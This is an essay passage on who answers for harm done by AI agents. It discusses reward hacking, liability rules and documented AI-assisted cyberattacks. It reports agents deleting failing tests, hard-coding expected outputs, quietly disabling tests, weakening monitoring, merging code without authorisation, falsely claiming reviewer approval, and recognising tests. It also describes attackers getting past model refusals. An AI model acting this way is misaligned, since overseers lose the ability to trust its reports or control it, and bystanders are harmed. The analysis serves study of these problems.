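Nobody in this story wanted the wrong price. The agent need not want anything to take a high-scoring shortcut, because training has made that shortcut more likely. If the designers kept a protected copy of the tests, deleting them would no longer work, but the agent might then write code that recognises the exact ages in the tests and returns the expected prices without calculating anything. A more capable agent can find more of these shortcuts, but it also needs them less because it can more often repair the program properly.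 Capability alone therefore does not determine whether reward hacking becomes more or less common.

Similar behaviour occurs in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes real sessions in which agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them. Other agents merged changes into a project's main code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their changes. The transcripts can't show that reward hacking in training caused this behaviour, but it is what one would expect if training had sometimes rewarded work for appearing finished.

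In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that models will circumvent their instructions and restrictions when that helps to complete a task, even if the user obviously would not want it. He connects this to *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals call for some of the same means, such as more access and fewer obstacles. A password that helps an agent repair a database would also help with almost anything else it might do on a company's computers. On this view, even an agent with an innocent task can have a reason to go around a restriction.

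### How the shares could change

Longer tasks could raise the share of harm that is unrequested even while agents become safer. Suppose, for illustration, that in one year people start a million agent runs of 50 steps each, and that one step in 10 million does harm nobody asked for. Those 50 million steps would produce 5 unrequested harms.

Some years later, people start 20 million runs of 500 steps each. The agents are now five times safer at each step, so one step in 50 million does unrequested harm. But the runs add up to 10 billion steps, so they produce 200 harms.

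Suppose also that in both years people deliberately misuse one run in 100,000, and each misused run causes one harm. Harms from misuse then rise from 10 to 200. Unrequested harm as a share of the total rises from a third (5 of 15) to a half (200 of 400).

The growth from one million runs to 20 million has no effect on the share, because it multiplies both kinds of harm equally. For a run of L steps, let h be the chance of unrequested harm at each step and m the chance that someone is misusing the run. Then:

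Unrequested share = Lh / (Lh + m)

Lh is the average number of unrequested harms in a run. It doubled in the example because runs became ten times longer while each step became only five times safer. If each step had become ten times safer, the share would have stayed at a third.

Other assumptions about the later year give quite different results. Each row of this table changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

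| Assumption about the later year | Unrequested harms | Harms from misuse | Unrequested share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Steps are 20 times safer than in the first year, not 5 | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| Safeguards stop half of the unrequested harms | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| Misuse triples, to 3 runs in 100,000 | 200 | 600 | 25% |
| Runs stay at 50 steps | 20 | 200 | 9% |

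The share falls below its original third in three of these rows and returns to a third in another. Anyone who predicts that it will rise therefore has to defend particular rates, which nobody has measured well. But the number of unrequested harms grows at least fourfold in every row, and faster growth in misuse does not help those affected, such as a clinic that has lost its appointments.

The calculation also leaves out careless use and gives every harm the same weight. If operators could have prevented half of the 200 unrequested harms by storing passwords properly, a supporter of the amplification view would count those as careless use. Weighting harms by their size could matter just as much, because a person who means to do damage usually picks a valuable target, while an agent's mistake may destroy a live database or a folder nobody needed.

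### Whether steps get safer as fast as runs get longer

A good reply to the capability argument is that longer time horizons require lower error rates at each step. Suppose that every step has the same independent chance of ruining the task. A model that finishes 50-step tasks half the time then fails at about 1.4% of its steps, and one that finishes 500-step tasks half the time fails at about 0.14%, so tasks that are ten times longer require roughly a tenth as many errors per step. If harmful steps were a constant fraction of errors, they would also become ten times rarer, and Lh would not change.

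Real failures are less random than this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest. Even so, it would be surprising if agents could do much longer work without making fewer mistakes per step, so a forecast that holds the error rate per step constant is probably too pessimistic.

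The capability argument therefore depends on harmful steps declining more slowly than ordinary errors, and reward hacking is one reason they might. Training removes errors that lower the score, but damage outside the task often doesn't affect the score, and deleting the failing test raised it. Developers can penalise such steps once they know about them, so the rate of harm depends partly on what they decide to measure, not on capability alone.

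Safeguards outside the model could also improve faster than the number of steps grows. In the flagged Claude Code sessions that Anthropic re-examined, serious unrequested actions were less than half as common under the automated check as under manual approval. This wasn't an experiment, and people may choose manual approval for different kinds of work, but it suggests that automated checks can do some of the checking that people no longer do. After the July intrusion, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and much more computing power for monitoring its models' written reasoning.

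Hobbhahn told the senators that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on good test results. If a model behaves better in tests than in real work, its measured rate of harm will fall faster than its actual rate. Monitoring ordinary sessions is less affected by this problem, though a model that could recognise a test might also learn to recognise monitoring.

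Misuse could also grow with capability. An agent that can carry out a three-day repair may be able to carry out a three-day break-in, which would attract people who lack the skill or patience to attempt one by hand. In the example, misuse would only have to double, to 2 runs in 100,000, to bring the unrequested share back to a third. Doubling isn't a large change, because the amount of misuse depends on what criminals find worthwhile.

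### What happens from one model to the next

The available measurements don't show that more capable models behave steadily worse. In June and July 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in simulated environments with some safeguards switched off. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports no egregious misalignment in any of the models. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, behaved better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini showed more worrying behaviour than comparable Claude models.

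Greater capability can accompany better conduct, as it did in OpenAI's o3 compared with GPT-4o. But the models also differed in their training, and the exercise cannot separate the effect of training from that of capability. The weaker results came especially from cooperation with harmful requests, which adds to deliberate misuse. A developer that fixes this fault could therefore raise the share of harm that no one requested simply by reducing misuse.

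*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 sessions of real coding work, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from the researchers' own use of agents. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, there was severe *monitor evasion*, meaning the agent weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. In 1.8%, there was severe *overselling*, such as declaring unfinished work done. Most of these incidents probably harmed nobody, but each removed a chance to catch a later mistake, which matters more when people check less of the work themselves.

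Anyone who repeats the study with newer models will have to account for session length. A rate of 1.9% per session would be about one case in 2,600 steps if sessions lasted 50 steps, and one in 26,000 if they lasted 500. Users would therefore notice no improvement if agents misbehaved a tenth as often per step but sessions became ten times longer.

### Consistent goals and erratic mistakes

Some people who worry about capable agents imagine a system that steadily pursues the wrong goal. Others expect something closer to an industrial accident. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

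Error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the average result is from the right one, and *variance* is how much the results differ from each other. Suppose a database repair should delete no bookings. Over four attempts, one agent deletes 10 bookings every time, while another deletes none in the first three attempts and 20 in the fourth. Both agents have an average squared error of 100. The first agent's error is all bias. The second deletes 5 bookings on average, so its squared bias is 25 and its variance is 75. Hägele and colleagues call the fraction of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0% for the first agent and 75% for the second.

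Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, questions about safety, and repairs to real software. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Longer attempts were also more incoherent than shorter attempts at the same software repair, although their scores were similar. This suggests that the pattern is not only due to hard tasks taking longer.

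Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The errors they did make were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. Errors can therefore become less consistent even as they become less frequent, and the study does not show that capable models do more harm. It does suggest that when they fail at long, difficult work, they will more often fail erratically than by steadily pursuing a goal.

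That conclusion depends on the score matching what the designers wanted, which Hägele and colleagues believe it did in their tasks. They warn that where a training objective is badly specified, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve, because a better model would pursue the wrong objective more reliably. In the ticket software, for example, an agent that has learned to delete failing tests will keep deleting them.

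Both kinds of failure count as unrequested harm, but they call for different precautions. In the experiments, averaging several attempts at the same question reduced variance and left bias unchanged. An agent usually can't average several deletions, because the first one destroys the data, so a check has to come before the command runs. A second agent reviewing each command would probably stop many erratic deletions, since it would seldom make the same mistake at the same moment. But it might well approve deleting the test if the same training had rewarded that shortcut in both agents.

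## The view that the companies that build AI should answer for it

People who hold the third view focus on the choices companies make before anyone uses an agent. Companies had designed the agent, chosen its safeguards and released it before it deleted the clinics' appointments, whether a saboteur told it to or it acted unasked. Supporters agree that a company should answer for the deletion but disagree about which one.

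### The agent as a product

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, chaired the September 2026 hearing at which Kokotajlo, Hobbhahn and Painter testified. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said of agents, as quoted in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He argued that if a company recklessly makes a product that crashes a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible. According to Krishnan, he told the hearing that every American manufacturer is already subject to such a rule. He also complained, MeriTalk reports, that AI executives warn of the end of the world but don't accept the blame for what their products do.

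But calling an agent a product doesn't make its maker pay for all the harm it causes. Herbosch (2025) explains in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that American law treats two kinds of defect differently. A manufacturing defect is a flaw introduced during production, such as a faulty sensor, and the maker pays for the harm however careful it was. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, and the maker generally pays only if it could reasonably have made the product safer. Harmful output from a model usually comes from its training, which lawyers tend to class as design, so whether the developer pays would generally depend on whether it took reasonable care. Herbosch would treat poor training data like a manufacturing defect, which would make developers pay regardless of fault.

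Hawley's own proposals also depend on fault. His AI LEAD Act of 2025 would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, according to Reason (2025). His later plan, now the AI Agent Accountability Act, covers both companies and users who are reckless in designing or deploying agents, respectively. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, went further and urged the senators to adopt strict liability, under which developers would pay whether or not they had been careless. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) calls for criminal penalties.

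### The company that puts the agent to work

The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) that whoever deploys an AI should be responsible for the harm it causes. They were writing after a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. A company that hires people to write summaries is responsible for their errors, they argue, so it should be responsible for a machine's errors too. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but it lost the case.

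Their main reason is that excusing companies for their AI systems' mistakes would encourage them to replace workers with AI even when the added mistakes cost more than the companies save. Suppose a clerk costs a company $50,000 a year and makes mistakes that cost customers $5,000, while an AI system costs $10,000 and makes mistakes that cost customers $60,000. A company that must pay for all mistakes keeps the clerk, because the clerk costs it $55,000 in total and the AI system would cost it $70,000. If the law excuses the company for the AI system's mistakes, the system costs it only $10,000, so it replaces the clerk and its customers lose $60,000.

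Schneier and Sanders accept that their rule could make some products unprofitable. Tests found mistakes in about 10% of Google's summaries, which Schneier and Sanders convert to 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That figure assumes that every search produces a summary, but the true number would still be large. They write that they are "OK with this outcome" if companies can't profitably run AI lawyers or doctors while being held responsible for what those systems say.

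Under this argument, the booking company would answer to the clinics because it put the agent to work. The developer of a coding tool would answer for the agents it deploys itself, but not necessarily for those its customers deploy. The blog post *Who is Liable for Flaws in an Op-Ed on AI Liability?* argues that Schneier and Sanders contradict this principle, which is their own. They ask whether Visa will take responsibility when a shopping agent buys something its owner didn't want, but under their principle the owner would be liable because the owner deployed the agent.

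Part of the trouble is that "deploy" is ambiguous. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* also puts liability on whoever deploys a model, but in its examples that is whoever runs the model. Anthropic would be liable for Claude even when running it on hardware rented from Google, and Google would be liable for the Chinese model Kimi if Google offered it on its own machines. Under that rule, the clinics would usually claim against the developer, because most developers run their own models for customers. One way to choose between the two readings is to ask which company could have prevented the harm at lower cost.

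### What a precaution costs and what it saves

The usual economic test comes from a case about a sunken barge. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept an attendant on board. He compared the burden of that precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under what lawyers now call the Hand formula, someone who leaves out a precaution is negligent if:

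B < P × L

Suppose a company sells a coding agent to 10,000 customers. Each customer faces a 0.1% chance per year that the agent will destroy data worth $300,000, so the expected loss is $300 per customer, or $3 million in total. A customer can buy a safeguard for $500, but that is more than the expected loss, so a customer who does without it isn't negligent. The company can build the same safeguard into the product for $200,000, or $20 per customer. Since this would prevent the whole $3 million in expected losses, a company that leaves the safeguard out is clearly negligent.

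Under a rule that blames only users, the provider pays nothing for the losses, so spending $200,000 would not reduce its liability. The customers sensibly refuse to spend $500 each to avoid a $300 risk. About ten of them lose $300,000 every year, and blaming them more severely doesn't help, because none of them has made a mistake. Some providers' contracts already work this way. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major provider whose terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

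A defender of the users-only rule could answer that the provider will build the safeguard anyway, because customers would gladly pay $20 more to avoid a $300 risk. This works if customers can tell a good safeguard from a bad one and the loss is their own, but often the loss falls on others. If the customer bears only $10,000 of each $300,000 loss and outsiders such as the clinics bear the rest, the customer's expected loss is $10, which is less than the safeguard costs.

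The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that whoever could have prevented such accidents most cheaply should bear their cost. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in a survey of liability rules, call this party the *cheapest cost avoider*. In the example, this party is the provider. Herbosch thinks it is generally the developer, who chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread their cost over all customers through the price.

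Jack Solowey reached the opposite conclusion with the same test in a 2024 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argued that a user who pays for legal advice about one known activity will usually spend less than a provider that has to guard against every possible violation. He was writing about securities law, where the same output can be lawful or unlawful depending on what the user is doing. By contrast, hardly any customer wants an agent to delete a live database without asking, and a provider can know that without knowing the customer's business. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) suggest a similar division as a starting point, with developers and deployers responsible for unpredictable failures of the system and users responsible for deliberate misuse. They add that reasonable people will disagree about who could avoid the harm at the lowest cost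 in a given case.

### A precaution that only the customer can take cheaply

The result is different for backups. Suppose each customer can keep a separate copy of its data, out of the agent's reach, for $10 a year, and that this cuts the loss from a deletion from $300,000 to $30,000. Backups for all 10,000 customers would cost $100,000 and save $2.7 million. Each customer knows which of its data matter and where a copy would be safe. The provider would have to find this out for every customer, and if that cost $400 each, it would spend $4 million, more than the backups would save.

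If the provider must always pay in full, a customer has no financial reason to spend the $10. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that this holds generally: under a simple strict liability rule, a victim who expects full compensation gains nothing by taking care. (In practice many customers would make backups anyway, since a lawsuit is a slow way to get a database back.)

Safeguards aren't perfect either. Suppose the provider's safeguard stops nine deletions in ten instead of all of them. The yearly totals for the 10,000 customers are then:

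| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Safeguard only | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Backups only | $100,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Both | $300,000 | $30,000 | $330,000 |

The lowest total requires both precautions, so a court that looked for a single cheapest avoider would choose the customers and stop at $400,000. A better rule would give each side a financial reason to take precautions. One such rule is strict liability with a defence of *contributory negligence*, under which the provider pays unless the customer failed to take reasonable care. A customer without a backup would bear its own expected loss of $30, so it spends $10 on one. The provider spends $200,000 on the safeguard because it lowers expected payments from $300,000 to $30,000.

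Hand divided the damages in his own case in much the same way. Workers from two other companies had checked the barge's mooring lines, but the lines gave way and the barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the attendant had left 21 hours before the barge broke loose. Hand let the barge's owner recover all the damages from the collision but only two thirds of those from the sinking, a third from each of the other companies. The attendant could not have kept the barge at its mooring, but, like a backup, he could have stopped the accident from becoming a total loss.

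In the dental case, the latest backup was eleven days old. By Hand's reasoning, the provider could owe the booking company for the deletion itself, but the booking company would bear part of the extra loss that a more recent backup would have prevented. The clinics could still claim from the booking company under its contract.

All these figures depend on knowing the probability of a deletion. The provider is best placed to estimate it, because it can learn from thousands of customers' sessions. But under a negligence rule, evidence that an agent is dangerous can be used in court against the company that collected it. A commenter on the forum post argues that companies might therefore prefer not to investigate. A strictly liable company pays for the harm whether or not it knew about the danger, so it has more reason to investigate. This seems a strong argument for strict liability as long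 as nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care for an agent.

### Uses that no maker can foresee

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that Hawley's proposal is like making car manufacturers pay when a robber uses one of their cars to get away. It argues that the people who commit a crime should answer for it. The hackers in its headline are a good example, since they plainly meant to deceive their targets by impersonating officials. But the getaway car, like the aimed gun, is a poor comparison for an agent that looks for a password against its instructions.

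Even for misuse, liability under the Hand formula depends on which precautions were available and how burdensome they were, so a maker need not foresee every purpose. A car manufacturer has no practical way to tell a getaway from a school run, but an agent's provider can easily require confirmation before any deletion of live data, without knowing why the user wants it. This would not stop a saboteur, who would confirm the deletion, and a model often can't tell a phishing email from legitimate marketing. The case against the provider is therefore weaker for deliberate misuse than for actions the user didn't request.

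Solowey also argues that people who have suffered a loss tend to sue whoever seems able to pay, so AI companies could regularly end up paying for wrongs that their users committed. Dividing the damages would reduce that problem, but only when the user can be found and has money.

### Models that nobody controls

The argument for holding the provider responsible assumes that it can keep safeguards in place. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the trained model for anyone to download, run and change. Whoever downloads it can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't correct downloaded copies. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model, runs it in a rented cloud, and the agent harms another company.

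According to the forum post, whoever runs a model should answer for the harm it causes, including a private person running the Chinese model DeepSeek at home. One commenter replies that this would do almost nothing to stop other people from running dangerous open models. Curl and Rozenshtein explain that this is because a court needs a defendant it can identify and reach, and it may be unable to do either with anonymous or foreign attackers. They also warn that where new companies can easily enter a market, rules that bind only established ones may push activity toward less scrupulous providers.

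The developer of an open model still chose to publish it, knowing that it could not take it back, which is a reason to expect more testing before release. But making the developer pay for everything that strangers later do with altered copies could end open publication, along with some real benefits. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that such models strengthen defence and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks open models are more likely to have the opposite effect.

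Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have proposed sorting AI systems by how much risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can be held to account for them. Their scheme allows for systems without an owner. They took the idea from medieval English law on dogs, foxes and wolves, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

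| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | *Pomeranian*: a city's chatbot that gives businesses wrong advice | *Fox*: an open model that thousands of programmers have copied and changed |
| Higher risk | *Pit bull*: a system that controls a car or decides which emergency patients come first | *Wolf*: agents that earn money and create more agents, with no human oversight |

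Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) compares AI agents to animals. Owners would pay for the harm that Pomeranians and pit bulls do, and pit bulls would face closer regulation. Society would mostly tolerate foxes, though a creator who shared a malicious model or was extremely careless could still be liable. The main aim with wolves would be to keep them away from anything dangerous. Agents would carry digital "dog tags" identifying their owner and permissions. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent without a tag, while a shop might let it browse but not buy. Insurance pools funded by the industry could compensate people harmed by wolves.

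The scheme sorts agents by their circumstances more than by their underlying model. Weinstock notes that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. A password to a live database does too. The booking company's agent was close to a Pomeranian while it was confined to the test environment and became a pit bull once it had that password. The agents behind the July 2026 intrusion were known to be OpenAI's, so they look more like pit bulls that got loose, though Harvard Magazine describes the intrusion as one version of the wolf scenario.

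Dog law also supports the case against developers less than it may seem to. When a dog bites, the victim usually sues its owner, not its breeder, and a dog's owner is more like an agent's operator than the company that trained the model. The Harvard proposal is therefore mainly an argument that someone should answer for every dangerous agent, and who that should be is still open to argument.

### Whether liability slows useful work

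RedState warns that heavy liability would discourage AI development while the United States competes with China, and several Republican senators also raised that competition at Hawley's hearing. The AI LEAD Act's sponsors reply, in a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, that the bill would give companies a reason to build safe systems without preventing innovation.

That reply leaves out one purpose of liability, which is to stop some activities. Schäfer and Schönenberger give the example of an activity that is worth 100 to a company, costs 80 in precautions and still causes 30 in damage. Under a negligence rule, the company takes the precautions and keeps the remaining 20, while other people bear the 30 in damage, so society is 10 worse off. Under strict liability, the company would also have to pay the 30, so it would give up the activity.

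But a developer doesn't collect all the benefits of its work either. Herbosch points out that using an imperfect system now may help improve it for people who will never pay the developer. If the activity in the example also brought other people benefits worth 25, its total benefit would be 125 against costs of 110, so it would be worth doing. A strictly liable company would still stop, because it would receive only 100 of the benefit but bear all 110 of the costs. Herbosch concludes that in some cases society should bear part of the risk. Nobody has measured these outside benefits for coding agents, so it isn't clear how much useful work strict liability would prevent.

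Solowey quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's prediction that AI providers would probably go bankrupt if they were fully liable for all their output. That prediction is a much weaker objection to a rule that makes a provider pay only when it has left out a precaution like the $20 safeguard. But under this milder rule, if a careful provider's agent deletes a database, the provider owes nothing and somebody else bears the loss.

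## How much of an AI-assisted attack is still the attacker's work

Deliberate attacks on computer systems fit the amplification view best, because somebody plainly means harm. But attackers can contribute very different amounts. Someone has to choose the target, decide to go ahead, know how to break in, and do the work, much of which is slow searching and testing. AI agents now do a lot of this, and a few attacks are documented well enough to show which parts people still did.

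### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, which it later attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and people did the rest.

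The people built the software that handed out tasks to many copies of Claude and kept track of the results. They also named the targets. Claude then mapped each target's systems and looked for weaknesses, but a person had to approve certain steps:

- moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them
- using stolen passwords to get further into the network
- choosing which data to take and keep

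Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes.

Claude also made mistakes. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

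Several outside experts doubted Anthropic's estimate. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen described the operation as "a hybrid model" and thought it closer to advanced automation than to autonomy. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but was alarmed by how much of the coordination the AI did. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that attackers leave, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement "a marketing stunt".

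Agents can now carry out multi-step tasks without human input, so some of the scepticism is out of date. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises the view, common in November 2025, that they could not yet do this. Beaumont's complaint still stands, since nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate the 80–90% figure.

The percentage also depends on what one counts. Using the longest times in Anthropic's two examples, a person worked for 10 minutes and Claude for four hours in one, and a person worked for 20 minutes and Claude for six hours in the other. The person's share of the total time was therefore 4% or 5%. If one counts only the decisions that Anthropic calls critical, people made 100% of them. People also did work to build the software, most of which an estimate of tactical work probably leaves out. The list of decisions is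 more useful than any of these percentages in a dispute about responsibility.

### A hundred break-ins for about $5,000

A year later, attackers had dropped most of the approvals. For *Inside Cairn* (2026), Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the internet for the control panels of Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents. Some owners had left their panels open to anyone, and more than 20 of these panels seemed to belong to criminals. Because they were open, Fagerland could read the attackers' instructions and follow the agents' progress.

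Cairn gives each project a starting point and a goal. The agents post what they discover on a shared board, decide what to try next, and carry on until they reach the goal or give up. A person can add hints to the board but doesn't have to.

The busiest attacker used 14 panels and more than 1,100 projects. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters story, describes a single Chinese-speaking hacker who began on 25 September 2026. Within about three weeks, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at more than 100. But Fagerland writes of a "cluster" and a "group", so several people may have been involved.

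The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. They outlined the attacker's preferred tactics but didn't single out Deere, the farm equipment maker, or SharkNinja, the appliance company, which were both among the victims. A typical task described its targets as working online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia with a certain amount of traffic, and noted that software had already checked that they accepted orders. Fagerland concluded that the attacker had automated much of the task input. The attacker seems to have chosen a kind of victim and used software to compile the list of targets.

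Successful break-ins took about 23 hours each, and a hundred of them add up to about 2,300 hours. Three weeks has only about 500 hours, so one person could not have followed them one after another, even without counting the more than a thousand failed attempts.

Fagerland estimated from the agents' activity that the computing cost $5,000, or $50 per break-in, but he had no bill to check this against. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) reports that he found a component whose name combined Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap Chinese model. He took this to mean that the attacker had used Anthropic's harness with DeepSeek's model.

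The damage is less clear than the number of break-ins. The attacker seems to have wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems in order to make money from it later. Reuters could not establish whether the attacker took any data. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the attack had reached only a separate product-support site. Cummins, an engine maker, was investigating a report about a supplier's website. Other attacks with AI agents have done serious harm. In September the security firm Gambit documented a series that breached 25 companies and took at least 600,000 credit card records.

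The open panels displayed victims' passwords and access keys to anyone who came across them, which the attackers probably never intended. A scan confirmed that 11% of the secrets it detected still worked. A criminal who steals a shop's password and then carelessly leaves it in public view has wronged the shop by exposing the password as well as by stealing it.

Some recent attacks need more work from a person. Unit 42, a threat research group, investigated another Chinese-speaking attacker whose agent found targets and started attacks by itself. But the confirmed damage came from weaknesses that the attacker exploited by hand.

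### What unskilled attackers gain

Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) that a criminal with only basic coding skills was selling ransomware made with AI. In a case from June 2026, an unskilled attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to break into at least 14 companies. The malware researchers OALABS obtained his working folder and records of more than 1,000 sessions with the two agents. His instructions were vague and full of typos, according to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*. The agents found the weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and produced a report on each victim. Claude objected nine times and Codex once, but he got past most of their refusals.

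The agents supplied most of the skill the attacker needed to break in, but they didn't make him a competent criminal. There is no evidence that he made any money. One of the machines he reached was connected to a bitcoin wallet worth about $4 million, but he couldn't open the encrypted file that held its keys. He had also used the same copy of Claude to improve his CV, which gave the researchers his real name.

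AI also helps skilled attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that automated much of its work and targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. It also describes a lone French-speaking activist who broke into at least 14 political and media organisations and built a search engine for exposing people's private data. Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored groups and individuals. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to profit from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so the degree of automation is a poor guide to the harm done.

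Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, looked for the same pattern in 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored how worrying each account's use of AI was, based on the attacker, Claude's contribution and the possible damage. The attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, which means it explains about 8% of the variation.

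Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About two thirds developed malware with it, but only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The share of people with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The scores also don't measure whether an attack succeeded.

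AI therefore lets skilled attackers work faster and against more victims at once, and it lets some unskilled people carry out break-ins they could not have managed alone. The evidence for the second effect comes mainly from individual cases, so it is hard to say how common it is.

### How investigators come across these cases

Developers publish the cases they can see and find interesting. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its sources as detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. The company says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical misuse. Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify the attackers' techniques. An attacker whom Anthropic never noticed, or who used another company's model, can't appear in either study.

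Anthropic also has mixed motives. By reporting a dangerous attack, it advertises how capable Claude is, but it also admits to customers and legislators that criminals got past its safeguards. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused those behind the November 2025 announcement of wanting "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Meta builds competing models, so LeCun wasn't a neutral judge either.

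Outside researchers tend to find careless attackers, which skews their evidence. NorForge could watch people who left their panels open, and OALABS got its records because the amateur had broken into a server whose owner knew the researchers. Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the panels, but he assumes that state-sponsored groups know how to secure theirs.

None of these collections can show what share of all attacks involves AI, or how much human work the average attack still takes, but they all report that the use of agents has spread. In Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet*, Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike says the company has found both advanced and very unsophisticated attackers using agents. Sherri Davidoff, who helps to poll security specialists every three months, says that almost none of them saw signs of AI in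 attacks a year earlier, but that it is now routine.

### Human intent without much human labour

The three best-documented attacks divide the work between people and agents quite differently.

| | Espionage, 2025 | Websites, 2026 | Amateur, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | People named each organisation | The attacker chose a kind of site, and software apparently supplied the list | He supplied a list of addresses |
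| Decision to proceed | People approved the main steps | The attacker set the goal at the start | He gave vague orders and later asked how to profit |
| Skill | People built the system, and Claude found and exploited weaknesses | Mostly the agents' | Almost entirely the agents' |
| Labour | Claude did 80–90%, by Anthropic's estimate | Agents did nearly all of it | Agents did nearly all of it |

In all three cases, a person wanted to break into other people's systems. This is true of the website campaign even if the attacker had never heard of Cummins. Someone who sends a thousand fake invoices intends to defraud whoever pays, without having picked out any of them. So the amplification view is right that these harms start with a person's intent, unlike intrusions that no person directed.

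It is less accurate about what the tools do. If AI only multiplied skill, the amateur would have achieved very little, because he had hardly any skill to multiply. The intent was his, but much of the ability came from the agents.

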